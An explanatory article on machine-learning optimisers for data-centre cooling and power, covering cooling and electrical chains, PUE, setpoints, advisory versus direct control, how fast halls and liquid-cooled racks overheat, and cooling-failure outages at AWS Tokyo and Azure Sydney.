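# AI recommendation and control systems for data-centre cooling and power, and the risk of overheating

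## Cooling, power and setpoints in a large data centre

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the electricity the servers draw turns into heat, so the building has to shed heat as fast as it takes in power. For decades engineers ran the fans, pumps and chillers by fixed rules. Since the mid-2010s some operators have added machine-learning software that predicts how the cooling system will respond to a change and picks the settings that should use the least energy. Related software forecasts electrical load and limits it. Some of these systems only advise the staff, while others change the settings themselves. Operators adopt them mainly to save electricity. The main danger is overheating, since servers may begin to shut down within minutes if a hall loses its cooling.

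### From the chip to the outside air

In most data centres, air carries heat away from the chips. Fans inside each server pull cool air in at the front, drive it across the hot components and blow it out at the back. The servers sit in tall frames called racks, which stand in rows with fronts facing fronts and backs facing backs, so that cold and hot aisles alternate. According to *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), a manual funded by the US Department of Energy, air warms by anywhere from 6 °C to more than 22 °C as it passes through a server. The air behind a busy rack can exceed 38 °C. Many operators close off the aisles with panels or plastic curtains, because hot air that leaks round to the front goes back into the servers.

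Air from the hot aisle passes to an air handler, a large cabinet with fans and a coil of pipes full of chilled water. The air transfers its heat to the water and returns to the cold aisle. Pumps send the warmed water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor moves the heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water. This water flows to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and removes the heat.

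Many sites depart from this standard route. When the weather is cool enough, operators can bypass the chiller and cool the water with the tower alone, or blow filtered outside air through the hall. Engineers call both methods free cooling. Microsoft's June 2026 account of its fleet lists designs that use direct outside air, air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Amazon uses air-based cooling 90% of the time and reserves water for when it is needed, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026).

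Air cooling becomes inadequate as racks get denser. The chipmaker NVIDIA notes that data centres once ran at about 20 kW per rack and that the largest can now support more than 135 kW. Such racks are still unusual. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed owners and operators for the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* and found that the most common density was 4–5 kW per rack, and that only 24% had any rack at 30 kW or above. But large AI models are trained and run on these dense racks, most of which need liquid cooling.

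In liquid cooling, a cold plate, which is a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits directly on the chip. Coolant flows through the channels, picks up heat and carries it to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's facility water without mixing the two liquids. The facility water then carries the heat outdoors to a cooling tower, a chiller or a dry cooler, which works much like a car radiator. Liquid moves heat so much better than air that it can cool the chips even when it is warm. Van Geet and Sickinger list standard classes for facility water, including one with a limit of 45 °C. At temperatures like that, a site in a mild climate may need no chiller. Many liquid-cooled racks still release some of their heat into the room, so their halls need air cooling as well.

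### From the grid to the rack

Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage and passes through transformers and switchgear to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries with the electronics to charge and discharge them. From there it goes to power distribution units, which split it among the racks, and finally to the power supply inside each server.

When the grid fails, an automatic switch signals the diesel generators to start. They take 5 to 10 seconds to reach stable output, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center*, though some need 30 seconds or more. The UPS powers the servers until the generators take over. Designers commonly size its batteries to last five minutes, or at least fifteen at sites built to the higher reliability tiers. In a typical block of a large data centre, a 3 MW generator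 backs up 2 MW of computing and 1 MW of cooling.

Cooling equipment commonly has no battery backup. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013), a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, reports that air-handler fans, chilled-water pumps, chillers and cooling towers typically have no UPS and may not have a generator either. The point about generators is probably out of date, at least for large sites, whose engineers now size generators for the cooling load as well. The lack of a UPS matters more, because after a grid failure the servers keep producing heat at the full rate while the fans and pumps are stopped, and a chiller needs some minutes to restart even once the generators are running.

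Liquid cooling leaves less time to respond when cooling fails. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* estimates that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second if the CDU pumps lose power. Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends there, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but it is hard to dispute that the time is short, because a cold plate holds very little liquid.

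### Power usage effectiveness

The industry measures its overhead with one ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its IT equipment. Operators normally calculate it over a full year, so that winter and summer both count. Suppose the servers, storage and network equipment at a site draw 10 MW on average, and cooling, electrical losses and lighting draw another 4 MW. The PUE is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.40. A site with no overhead would score 1.0, the minimum.

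Donnellan and colleagues found an average PUE of 1.52 in 2026, from 644 responses, down from 2.50 in 2007. Most of the improvement came before 2014, when operators adopted cheap measures such as warmer supply air and closed aisles. The average has barely moved in the past seven years because old buildings stay in service. The large cloud companies do far better. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives 1.09 for its whole fleet in 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports 1.14 for the same year, and Microsoft reports 1.17 for the twelve months to June 2025.

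These figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft counts only sites that it fully owns and that had run for a full year, and its regional figures range from 1.16 in the Americas to 1.28 in Asia and the Pacific. Climate alone can change the ratio considerably. PUE is most useful for tracking one site over time or trends across many sites.

Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much electricity an optimiser (software that chooses settings using a learned or physical model) could save. Cutting overhead by a tenth would reduce a site's electricity use by about 3.4% at a PUE of 1.52, but by less than 1% at 1.09. So the companies best placed to build such software have the least overhead left to remove, though even a fraction of a percent of their consumption is a lot of electricity.

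### Controllers and setpoints

An optimiser sits above older layers of control, which operate the equipment directly. The lowest layer consists of local controllers, small industrial computers with fixed logic, each attached to a particular machine such as a chiller or an air handler. A local controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and adjusts a motor or valve to close the gap. The usual method is PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, which bases the correction on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. PID control holds a temperature well, but, as *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) points out, it cannot pursue a wider objective such as lower energy use.

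The building management system is the supervisory software above the local controllers. It gathers readings from across the plant and sends setpoints down to them. It follows written rules, called the sequence of operations, such as starting a second chiller above one load and lowering the water temperature above another. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that such rules rarely come close to the best possible settings, because the number of combinations is enormous, the best one changes with weather and load, and the equipment's behaviour changes with age. The optimiser is an optional third layer that takes over the choice of setpoints and leaves the other layers in place.

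The main setpoints in a large plant are these:

| Setpoint | What the local controller adjusts to hold it |
|---|---|
| Supply-air temperature | Chilled-water valve on the air handler |
| Air pressure under a raised floor | Speed of the air-handler fans |
| Chilled-water supply temperature | Chiller compressor |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water pipes | Pump speed |
| Condenser-water temperature | Speed of the cooling-tower fans |
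| Facility-water temperature and flow, in liquid cooling | Tower or dry-cooler fans, and pumps |

In a liquid-cooled plant, the supervisory layer can have very few variables to control. At the US supercomputer Frontier, it controls only the flow rate and supply temperature of the water, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026).

Setpoints must keep the air entering the servers within certain temperature limits. The recommended range is 18 to 27 °C, according to the 2021 guidelines of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, which Van Geet and Sickinger reproduce. The allowable range is wider, at 15 to 32 °C for the strictest class of equipment covered. Manufacturers test whether their machines function across the allowable range, but not how reliable they are there. Warm air costs less to supply than cold, so running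 near the top of the recommended range saves money. Van Geet and Sickinger suggest 25 to 26 °C to leave some room for error. They also advise raising the temperature in small steps and controlling it from sensors at the server inlets rather than in the air returning to the air handlers. An average reading can look normal even when one badly placed rack draws in its own exhaust.

### Why one setting disturbs another

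Warmer chilled water saves energy at the chiller because the compressor works across a smaller temperature difference. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that each degree Celsius saves about 3.5% of chiller power. But warmer water also removes less heat from the air passing over the coil. Either the pumps and air-handler fans speed up to compensate, or the air in the cold aisle gets warmer and the server fans speed up. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so even a modest increase in speed uses considerably more power.

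In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the chillers at the 14 MW site draw 1.4 MW and the server fans 0.4 MW. The operator raises the water and air temperatures by 8 °C, taking the server inlets from 25 °C to 33 °C. At 3.5% per degree, the chillers use 28% less power, a saving of about 0.39 MW. Van Geet and Sickinger give the example of a server whose fans turn 30% faster over this rise. If the site's fans do the same, their power increases by a factor of about 2.2 (1.3 cubed) to 0.88 MW, which is 0.48 MW more than before. Overall, the site uses about 0.09 MW more electricity.

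Its PUE, though, has improved from 1.40 to 1.34. PUE is total power divided by computing power, and server fans count as computing equipment, so the power they waste is included in both figures, while power wasted on cooling is included only in the total. An optimiser that minimised PUE would therefore pick the worse setting.

The example is deliberately extreme, since 33 °C is outside even the allowable range for the strictest class. Van Geet and Sickinger write that the cooling savings are usually much larger than the extra fan power, and that warmer water also lengthens the part of the year when the chillers can stay off. But the example shows that the best value of one setpoint depends on all the others, as well as on the load and the weather, which is the argument for using a model of the whole plant to choose setpoints.

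### Advice and direct control

An operator can use such a model in advisory mode, where a person decides whether to apply the optimiser's proposed settings, or in direct control, where the settings go to the plant without anyone approving each one. Google has used both. Its first system, built with the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2016, made recommendations that staff carried out by hand. The successor, announced in 2018 in DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, controlled the cooling itself.

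Even under direct control, the software normally writes only setpoints. Local controllers still run the machines, and a chiller keeps the built-in program that protects it from damage under abnormal conditions. The building management system can add its own checks. When Luo and colleagues tested direct control in two commercial buildings, the management system could alter an unsafe setting before passing it on, or return to its ordinary rules.

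Direct control removes the operator who would otherwise approve each change, largely for the sake of speed. The system that Luo and colleagues tested chose twelve settings every five minutes, or 288 rounds of decisions a day. No control-room shift would review all of those carefully. An advisory system therefore has to propose changes less often, or its users have to accept that many proposals will lapse, and either choice loses some of the saving.

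### Overheating and "thermal runaway"

Thermal runaway is a temperature rise that feeds itself, though people in the industry often use the term for a data hall that heats up quickly. A hall without cooling heats up because its servers go on giving off about as much heat as before, and the heat builds up. The rise feeds itself only if the warmth also increases the heat output or weakens the remaining cooling, as can happen when server fans speed up.

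The same term has an older and more exact use for lithium-ion batteries, which many data centres now have in their UPS rooms. A cell that gets too hot, through damage, a defect or overcharging, can start chemical reactions that release heat, which speeds up the reactions further. The cell may vent flammable gas, catch fire and trigger the same reactions in neighbouring cells. This can happen while every fan and chiller in the building is working normally, and turning up the cooling will not reliably stop it once it starts. It is a problem of battery chemistry and fire protection. A badly chosen setpoint can cause the other kind of overheating, in which the servers get too hot because the plant removes less heat than they produce.

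## How fast a data hall overheats when cooling stops

When cooling stops, the servers go on producing heat, which collects in the air, the equipment and any water still circulating. The temperature then follows from an energy balance:

dT/dt = (heat produced − heat removed) ÷ heat capacity

The left side is the rate at which the temperature T changes. Heat produced and heat removed are flows in kilowatts, or kilojoules per second. Heat capacity is the energy, in kilojoules, needed to warm everything that absorbs the heat by 1 °C. In normal operation the two flows are equal and the temperature holds steady. If cooling fails completely, the heat removed falls to almost nothing, and the equation gives a rough ride-through time, which is the time between the loss of cooling and the moment equipment passes its temperature limit:

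ride-through time ≈ heat capacity × (limit − starting temperature) ÷ heat produced

The heat capacity is the hard part to estimate, because the air, metal and water in a data hall warm at different speeds.

### A worked example for an air-cooled room

Lin and colleagues modelled a room 30 m long, 24 m wide and 4 m high, containing 400 kW of servers. The room holds 2,880 m³ of air, which weighs about 3,500 kg and takes about 3,500 kJ to warm by 1 °C. If the servers heated only the air, its temperature would rise by 0.11 °C a second (400 ÷ 3,500), or about 7 °C a minute. Air supplied at 20 °C would pass the allowable limit of 32 °C in under two minutes.

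But the room also contains 100 racks weighing 545 kg each. Steel takes about 0.5 kJ per kilogram to warm by 1 °C, so the racks need roughly 27,000 kJ per degree, nearly eight times as much as the air. If they warmed at the same rate as the air, the temperature would rise by only 0.8 °C a minute. The true rate starts near the rate for air alone and falls towards this lower one, because heat takes time to pass into the metal. Running servers also slow the rise, even though their interiors are already hot, because warmer inlet air carries less heat out of them and the chassis absorbs the difference.

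Lin and colleagues put the initial temperature rise after cooling stops at 5 °C a minute or more, depending on the density and layout of the room. In their model of a smaller room where cooling never returned, the temperature rose by an average of about 4 °C in the first 30 seconds, 2 °C in the next 30, and less than 3 °C over the following four minutes.

In the 400 kW room, a generator restarts the fans and pumps after one minute. The air cools briefly because the pipes still hold cold water, then warms again as that water warms. The air temperature peaks at about 41 °C after 12 minutes, when the chiller comes back, and returns to an acceptable level at about 17 minutes.

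These curves come from an engineering model published by Schneider Electric, which sells backup power and cooling equipment. The model treats the air as perfectly mixed, so it cannot show hot spots. It also ignores the walls of the larger room, which would slow the temperature rise. A more detailed simulation of the smaller room showed the "cold" aisles becoming hotter than the hot aisles, as the racks drew in their own exhaust.

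### Measurements in an air-cooled room

In 2018 Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues measured ride-through times in a laboratory data centre at Binghamton University in New York. They ran 242 servers at full load in 16 cabinets, which drew 88 kW in total, or 5.5 kW per cabinet. An air handler supplied air at 15 °C to an enclosed cold aisle. The team then stopped the air handler's fan and left the servers running. They kept the aisle doors closed in one test and opened them five minutes after the fan stopped in another.

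| Sensors and doors | Minutes to 27 °C | Minutes to 32 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors at the inlets, doors closed | 20–40 | 44 for one server model; two stayed below |
| Separate sensors at the inlets, doors opened | 9–14 | 26 for one server model; two stayed below |
| Sensors inside the servers, doors closed | 6–9 | 11–30 |
| Sensors inside the servers, doors opened | 8–9 | 24–26 |

The times in the first row are long for two reasons. With the doors closed, the servers' own fans pulled cold air from under the floor and through the stopped air handler, whose coil was still cold. The room would have heated faster if the chilled water had failed. The room also started at 15 °C, about 10 °C colder than the supply air that Van Geet and Sickinger recommend for saving energy. A hall that followed their recommendation would have had little of the margin between 15 °C and 27 °C left when cooling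 stopped.

Closed aisles do not always slow overheating. Lin and colleagues warn that when coolers placed between the racks lose power, hot exhaust leaks into the enclosed aisle and server inlets warm quickly. The enclosure helped at Binghamton because the servers could draw on a reservoir of cold air.

Disagreement between sensors also makes such a room harder to control. In one server model, the internal sensors reached 32 °C after 11 minutes because hot air was flowing back inside the chassis through an empty power-supply bay. The separate sensors at the inlets never reached that temperature. The processor temperatures agreed with the separate sensors, so the internal readings were misleading, but this model still uses them to set its fan speed.

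### Liquid cooling when the pumps stop

For a liquid-cooled rack, it helps to split the heat removed into two parts. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a balance that can be written as:

C × dT/dt = Q − (T − T_room)/R − γṁ(T − T_in)

C is the heat capacity of the chips, cold plates, pipes and coolant, and Q is the heat from the computing work. The second term on the right is the heat that leaks into the room through a thermal resistance R. The last term is the heat the coolant carries away. It depends on the flow ṁ, a conversion factor γ, and the difference between the rack temperature and T_in, the temperature of coolant arriving from the CDU.

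If the pumps stop, ṁ falls to zero and the last term disappears. The effective heat capacity also shrinks, because each chip then heats only its own cold plate and the little coolant inside it. If the pumps keep running but the building stops removing heat, the last term shrinks gradually as T_in rises with each circuit. All the coolant in the loop absorbs heat in the meantime, so the chips take much longer to overheat.

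In 2017, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia tested a rack of 14 servers with processors rated at 80 to 160 W (*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*). They turned off both coolant pumps and timed how long the hottest processors took to start throttling, which means slowing down to produce less heat. This took 23 seconds at full load with coolant at 45 °C, and 56 seconds at a quarter of full load.

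The team concluded that a failure of this kind could shut down a data centre in less than a minute. They measured throttling and restarted the pumps before the chips could be damaged, so the shutdown is an inference. It is a reasonable one for a busy site, since a heavily throttled server does little useful work. The least powerful processors did not throttle during a 60-second failure.

ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, puts the time from loss of flow to throttling at full load at about 30 seconds. That figure probably comes from the same experiments, and the hardware behind it was also rated at no more than 160 W. For comparison, air-cooled servers have time constants of 5 to 10 minutes, meaning they take that long to complete about 63% of their temperature change after a sudden change in conditions.

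The Binghamton results allow a rough estimate for newer chips. The tested processor produced about 140 W and warmed from 61 °C to its throttling limit of 87 °C in 23 seconds, so the chip and its cold plate had a heat capacity of about 0.12 kJ per degree. A 1,000 W chip on the same plate would warm by about 8 °C a second and go from 61 °C to 87 °C in about three seconds. Large accelerators have bigger cold plates, and pumps take a moment to slow down, both of which add time. With three times the heat capacity, the chip would take about ten seconds to reach the limit.

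Vertiv's estimate of under a second looks like an extreme case, because the chip would have to start within about 8 °C of its limit. According to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, recent measurements found air-cooled AI accelerators running at about 50 to 72 °C, while NVIDIA's older V100 chip throttles at about 85 °C. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds, which is more plausible, though it too comes from a vendor and gives no test data.

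Published measurements of how fast racks above 100 kW overheat when cooling fails are scarce. In its call, ASHRAE describes research on such failures as limited and asks for tests on chips of up to 1,000 W, in a project that would start in April 2026 at the earliest. Vendors have shown that they can cool very dense racks, but this doesn't establish how fast those racks heat up without cooling. DatacenterDynamics reported that Accelsius kept the hottest processor in a 250 kW rack below its throttling limit with cooling water at 40 °C, in a test where the cooling worked throughout.

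Other kinds of liquid cooling allow more time than ordinary cold plates. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate that ordinary cold plates leave only seconds after a pump failure before servers overheat. Cold plates in which the coolant boils leave about 30 to 60 seconds, because the boiling continues for a while without a pump. Servers submerged in a tank of coolant have minutes, and often tens of minutes if the tank starts at a moderate temperature or the servers are partly loaded.

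### Liquid cooling when the pumps run but the heat has nowhere to go

In 2019, Puvvadi, Desu and colleagues compared two cooling failures on one rack of 16 servers (*Flow Disruptions and Mitigation in Virtualized Water-Cooled Data Centers*). When they stopped the rack's own pumps, the processors throttled within 35 seconds. When they cut off the building's water but left the rack pumps running, the processors did not throttle during the test. All the server fans reached full speed after about 31 minutes, and the team judged that operators would need to have moved the work elsewhere by then.

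That rack drew less than 5 kW, and Puvvadi and colleagues put the cooling stored in its water at about 2,541 kJ. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 AI processors, draw 120 to 140 kW. A 130 kW rack would use up the same amount of stored cooling in about 20 seconds.

Suppose the coolant loop serving a modern 130 kW rack holds 200 litres, an invented but plausible volume, and that all the heat goes into the coolant. Each litre absorbs about 4 kJ per degree, so the loop absorbs 800 kJ per degree and warms by 0.16 °C a second, or about 10 °C a minute. If the pumps keep running and the chips can tolerate coolant 25 °C warmer than usual, they have about two and a half minutes. If they can tolerate only 5 °C, they have about 30 seconds. If the pumps stop, they have a few seconds in either case.

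Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of CRAH Unit Partial Failure in Hybrid-Cooled Data Centers* (2024), tested a setup closer to this example, using electric heaters to imitate AI servers, with 129 kW spread over three racks. The CDUs passed the coolant's heat to the room air, which two air handlers cooled. When the researchers stopped one air handler, the air reaching the CDUs rose from about 21 °C to as much as 33 °C, and the coolant rose from about 40 °C to 45 °C. The hottest heater case went from 80 °C to its limit of 85 °C in 15 minutes. It would have reached the limit sooner if the other air handler had also stopped.

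### When overheating becomes thermal runaway

In most of these cases the rise does not speed itself up much. For thermal runaway in the strict sense, a slight rise in temperature must increase heat output by more than it increases heat removal:

d(heat produced)/dT > d(heat removed)/dT

If this holds, a small rise in temperature widens the gap between the two flows, so the temperature rises further and faster. Otherwise, the rise narrows the gap and the temperature settles.

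Transistors leak some current even when switched off, and they leak more when hot, so a chip produces more heat as it warms. Alkharabsheh and colleagues found that leakage added 6%, or about 8 W, to the power of a fully loaded processor as it warmed by 26 °C before throttling. That is about 0.3 W per degree. In normal operation, the coolant removed 105 W from a chip 16 °C warmer than itself, or about 6.5 W per degree. So while the coolant flowed, heat removal rose with temperature about twenty times as fast as leakage did.

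Once the flow stopped, the chip could lose heat only to the circuit board and the surrounding air. By a rough estimate, this heat loss rose by about 1 W for each degree the chip warmed, which was more than the rise in leakage power. The processor was therefore probably not in strict thermal runaway, even with its pumps off. It was heading for a temperature at which heat loss would again match heat generation, but that temperature was far above its limit. A chip with more leakage would have a smaller margin against runaway, and leakage grows more steeply as chips get hotter.

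Server fans create another feedback, because they speed up in warm air and then give off more heat themselves. According to ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021), fan power had fallen to 2% of server power or less in many machines, but is commonly 10–20% in some of the densest. At that share, the fans in a 50 kW rack use 5–10 kW. Faster fans carry more heat out of the servers while the cooling plant is working, but once it stops, they mostly move the heat into a room that cannot get rid of it.

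In the experiment by Puvvadi and colleagues, the fans ran at full speed even though they could do little to cool the processors, whose cold plates sat under insulating plastic covers. This feedback stops once the fans reach top speed.

When the air handlers stop or supply too little air, the servers draw in their own exhaust. This recirculated air is warmer, so it removes less heat from the chips, and the exhaust becomes hotter still.

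Throttling interrupts all of these feedbacks by reducing the heat that processors produce. In the experiment by Puvvadi and colleagues, the processors reduced their clock speed from 3.1 GHz to 0.7 GHz when they reached 93 °C. Alkharabsheh and colleagues saw chip temperatures level off once throttling began. If throttling is not enough, a thermal trip automatically shuts down the server or chip, so the servers cannot keep heating the hall indefinitely.

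The usual result is lost computing time, but hardware damage is possible. Davis and Bizo list chip damage among the possible effects of a pump failure. Vertiv adds that memory, power regulators and storage may be less well protected than the processor and may stay hot for longer after it shuts down.

### Efficient settings and ride-through time

Warmer setpoints save energy but leave less time to respond when cooling stops. In the air-cooled example, raising the supply air from 20 °C to 25 °C reduces the margin below the 32 °C limit from 12 °C to 7 °C, which cuts the ride-through time by about 40%. An optimiser that minimises energy use will reduce this margin unless its designers prevent it.

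The margin is narrower still for the densest air-cooled servers, for which ASHRAE recommends 18 to 22 °C and allows no more than 25 °C. A hall at 22 °C that warmed by 5 °C a minute would reach the limit in 36 seconds, well before the generator in Lin and colleagues' example had started.

Liquid-cooled servers lost less time from running warmer. At full load, the processors tested by Alkharabsheh and colleagues lasted 34 seconds with coolant at 20 °C and 23 seconds with coolant at 45 °C. The simple formula predicts that the colder coolant would nearly double the time, but it increased it by only about half. Reducing the load to a quarter helped far more. The case for warm coolant is fairly strong where the pumps have backup power, since 11 extra seconds would not cover a generator start that takes up to a minute. Warm coolant does have a drawback in normal operation, as *Energy-Aware Computing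 in the Year 2026* (2026) points out, because it makes the chips hotter and temperature affects their leakage.

Denser racks shorten the time more directly. Twice the heat in the same equipment warms it twice as fast, and Davis (2025), in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*, reports that manufacturers plan AI racks of 200 kW and above within a few years. Operators can make up for density with tanks of cold water, which the pumps draw on until the chillers restart. For their model room, Lin and colleagues calculated how large a tank would keep the server inlets below 32 °C:

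| Power per rack | Total server load | Tank with a 12-minute chiller restart | Tank with a 5-minute chiller restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 100 kW | none | none |
| 4 kW | 400 kW | 4.9 m³ | 1.3 m³ |
| 8 kW | 800 kW | 14.4 m³ | 4.9 m³ |
| 12 kW | 1,200 kW | 26.5 m³ | 9.5 m³ |

Tripling the load from 400 kW to 1,200 kW requires a tank more than five times as large, because the amount of metal in the room stays the same and the water has to absorb nearly all the extra heat. By the same arithmetic, a 130 kW liquid-cooled rack would need about 2.2 m³ of cold water to last 12 minutes, if the water could warm by 10 °C.

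Spare cooling capacity matters most after the plant restarts. If the chillers can remove only as much heat as the servers produce, the hall stays as hot as it was when they restarted. In Lin and colleagues' example, a 400 kW room has 600 kW of cooling, which leaves 200 kW to remove the stored heat, so the room cools about half as fast as it warmed. With less spare capacity, it would stay hot for longer. Very warm water can also prevent chillers from restarting.

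A pump failure can be harmless if there is a spare pump. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues stopped one of the two pumps in their rack, the coolant flow fell by about a third and the chip temperature rose by less than 1 °C.

Backup power for the pumps is the most valuable protection in a liquid-cooled hall, because it keeps coolant flowing when mains power fails, so the equipment takes minutes rather than seconds to overheat even if heat rejection stops. Davis and Bizo recommend battery power for the pumps that feed the cold plates. In air-cooled rooms, backup power for the pumps has a smaller but still useful effect. In the model by Lin and colleagues, battery power for the air-handler fans alone helped modestly. Powering the chilled-water pumps as well removed the initial temperature spike, because the cold water in the pipes kept circulating.

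A quick-start chiller or a tank of cold water can limit the second rise, which happens before the chiller restarts. Standard chillers take 10 to 15 minutes to restart, and newer ones take 4 to 5. In the same model, a quick-start chiller lowered the peak from 41 °C to about 37 °C, while a 2.3 m³ tank of cold water kept the room close to the limit until the standard chiller restarted. With the tank, the quick-start chiller and the backed-up fans and pumps, the room never exceeded 32 °C. A tank costs much less than putting a chiller on battery power.

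More recent work supports the emphasis on stored water. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes how the engineering consultancy Cundall modelled high-density and lower-density sites losing mains power. In one scenario with neither backup power for the cooling nor stored water, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Backup power for pumps and fans delayed the rise, but stored water made the largest difference. In a live test in October 2025, water temperatures at the storage tanks were within 0.2 °C of the model's predictions. This comparison covered the water side of the plant, so it provides little evidence about how quickly chips overheat.

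Operators can also gain time by moving work off the affected servers. Puvvadi and colleagues ran 94 virtual machines (software computers that can move between physical ones) on their rack. When they moved the machines in batches of four, each took 11 to 37 seconds on average, depending on the task. When they moved them all at once, the machines competed for the network and disks, and the average rose to between 3 and 19 minutes. Half an hour of stored cooling gives operators time to move the machines in batches, but they can't do so when a pump failure throttles the processors in 35 seconds.

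## Cooling failures at large cloud data centres

In the experiments described so far, researchers stopped the cooling on purpose, so they knew what they had turned off. In a real failure, staff have to find the fault while the hall warms, often at night and sometimes without working sensors. Most public knowledge of such failures comes from reports that the large cloud companies publish on some of their outages. These companies group their data centres into availability zones, which they design to fail independently.

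In the three best-documented cases, most of the cooling machinery was still in working order. It stopped because of a software bug or a brief power disturbance, and stayed off because the automatic controls did not restart it.

### AWS Tokyo, August 2019

The Tokyo outage began in software that sat above the local controllers, where an optimiser would also sit. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019) traced the overheating to a system used "to control and optimize" the company's cooling. The system ran on several hosts so that one could take over if another failed. It included code from an outside supplier for communicating with fans, chillers and temperature sensors. It reached some of these devices directly and others through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), a common type of local controller.

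On 23 August 2019, the control system was moving its work away from one of the hosts. During such a handover, the new host has to collect the latest readings from the cooling equipment and the other control systems. A bug in the supplier's logic caused far too many exchanges between the control system and the devices, and the control system stopped responding.

AWS had designed the cooling equipment to switch to maximum cooling if the control system failed, and to stay there until the system recovered. This worked in most of the data centre, but in a small part the cooling shut down instead. Staff then tried a second safeguard, a "purge" mode that bypasses the control system and quickly blows hot air out of the building. The purge also failed in the affected areas, and the temperature began to rise.

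Both safeguards, maximum cooling and purge mode, failed because the PLCs that ran some of the air handlers had also stopped responding. The staff did not know this at first, because the loss of the control system had left them with very little information about the state of the cooling. They had to inspect and reset each affected piece of equipment by hand, and found the unresponsive PLCs as they did so. Cooling returned once they had reset the PLCs.

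Servers began to shut down from the heat at 12:36 local time. Staff restored the cooling at 15:21, and most of the affected virtual servers and storage volumes had recovered by 18:30. AWS did not publish when the control system failed, so the ride-through time is unknown. The heat and the loss of power damaged some machines, and AWS had to retire a few of them.

The outage also made it harder for customers to move their work. At 13:21, attempts to start new virtual servers in the affected zone began to fail. Some launch requests elsewhere in the region also began to fail, including those from the service that adds servers automatically. Engineers fixed the regional problem at 14:51, but launches in the affected zone kept failing until 16:05.

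AWS disabled the type of handover that had triggered the bug, trained the local staff to recognise and reset the fault, and began altering the air handlers so that purge mode would bypass the PLCs completely. The last change is the most important, because it removes the part that both safeguards shared. AWS wrote that it was confident staff could now reset the system before customers noticed a problem. That seems optimistic, since the first attempt took at least two and three-quarter hours, though staff probably spent much of that time finding the fault.

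When AWS published this account, it was still investigating with its suppliers how the bug had affected the PLCs. A natural guess is that the flood of messages overwhelmed them. AWS did not describe the system as using machine learning, and the bug was in how the system exchanged data, not in how it chose setpoints. The case is still directly relevant to optimisers because a fallback controller protects a hall only if it keeps working when the software above it fails, and in Tokyo some of the fallback hardware failed at the same time.

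### Azure Sydney, August 2023

At 08:41 UTC on 30 August 2023, early evening in Sydney, the voltage dipped briefly at a group of Microsoft data centres. Lightning had struck electrical equipment 18 miles away, according to Microsoft's final review, quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels*. The dip shut down chillers at several buildings. Some restarted automatically, but 13 needed a manual restart.

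The two worst-affected data halls were adjoining and shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. All five running chillers stopped and only one standby unit started, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, as reported in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The halls needed at least four chillers, so the one still running could remove only about a quarter of the heat at full load.

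A chiller needs water flowing through it before it can run, so its controls must first signal a pump to start. During Microsoft's Sydney outage, the pumps never received that signal from the chillers. Microsoft did not yet know why when it wrote its preliminary review, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*.

The chillers were on the roofs, and only three of the people on duty were available to reset them. The three reached the roof an hour after the voltage dip, according to The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023). They then restarted the chillers in sequence, moving from one data centre to the next. The five chillers that cooled the two halls were last on their route. By the time the team got there, the water in the loop was too warm for the chillers to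 restart.

This lockout is a normal protective feature. Very warm water can damage a chiller, so its controls prevent it from starting above a certain water temperature. In Sydney, the servers kept heating the water, which kept the chillers locked out when the halls most needed cooling. The one working chiller could not keep up, so the only solution was to produce less heat.

Some equipment had already begun to shut itself down as the halls warmed. Staff tried repeatedly to restart the five chillers and had given up by 11:15, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). At 11:34, almost three hours after the voltage dip, they began to shut down the remaining servers, storage and network equipment remotely. This let the water cool enough for the chillers to restart at 12:12. The halls were back at a normal temperature by 13:30, and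 all the equipment had power again by 15:10.

Turning off part of the load earlier might have kept the water below the lockout temperature and the rest of the load running. But this would have meant cutting off some customers while staff still hoped to restart the chillers in time. Microsoft did not publish the water temperatures, so it is hard to know how late staff could have acted and still avoided the lockout.

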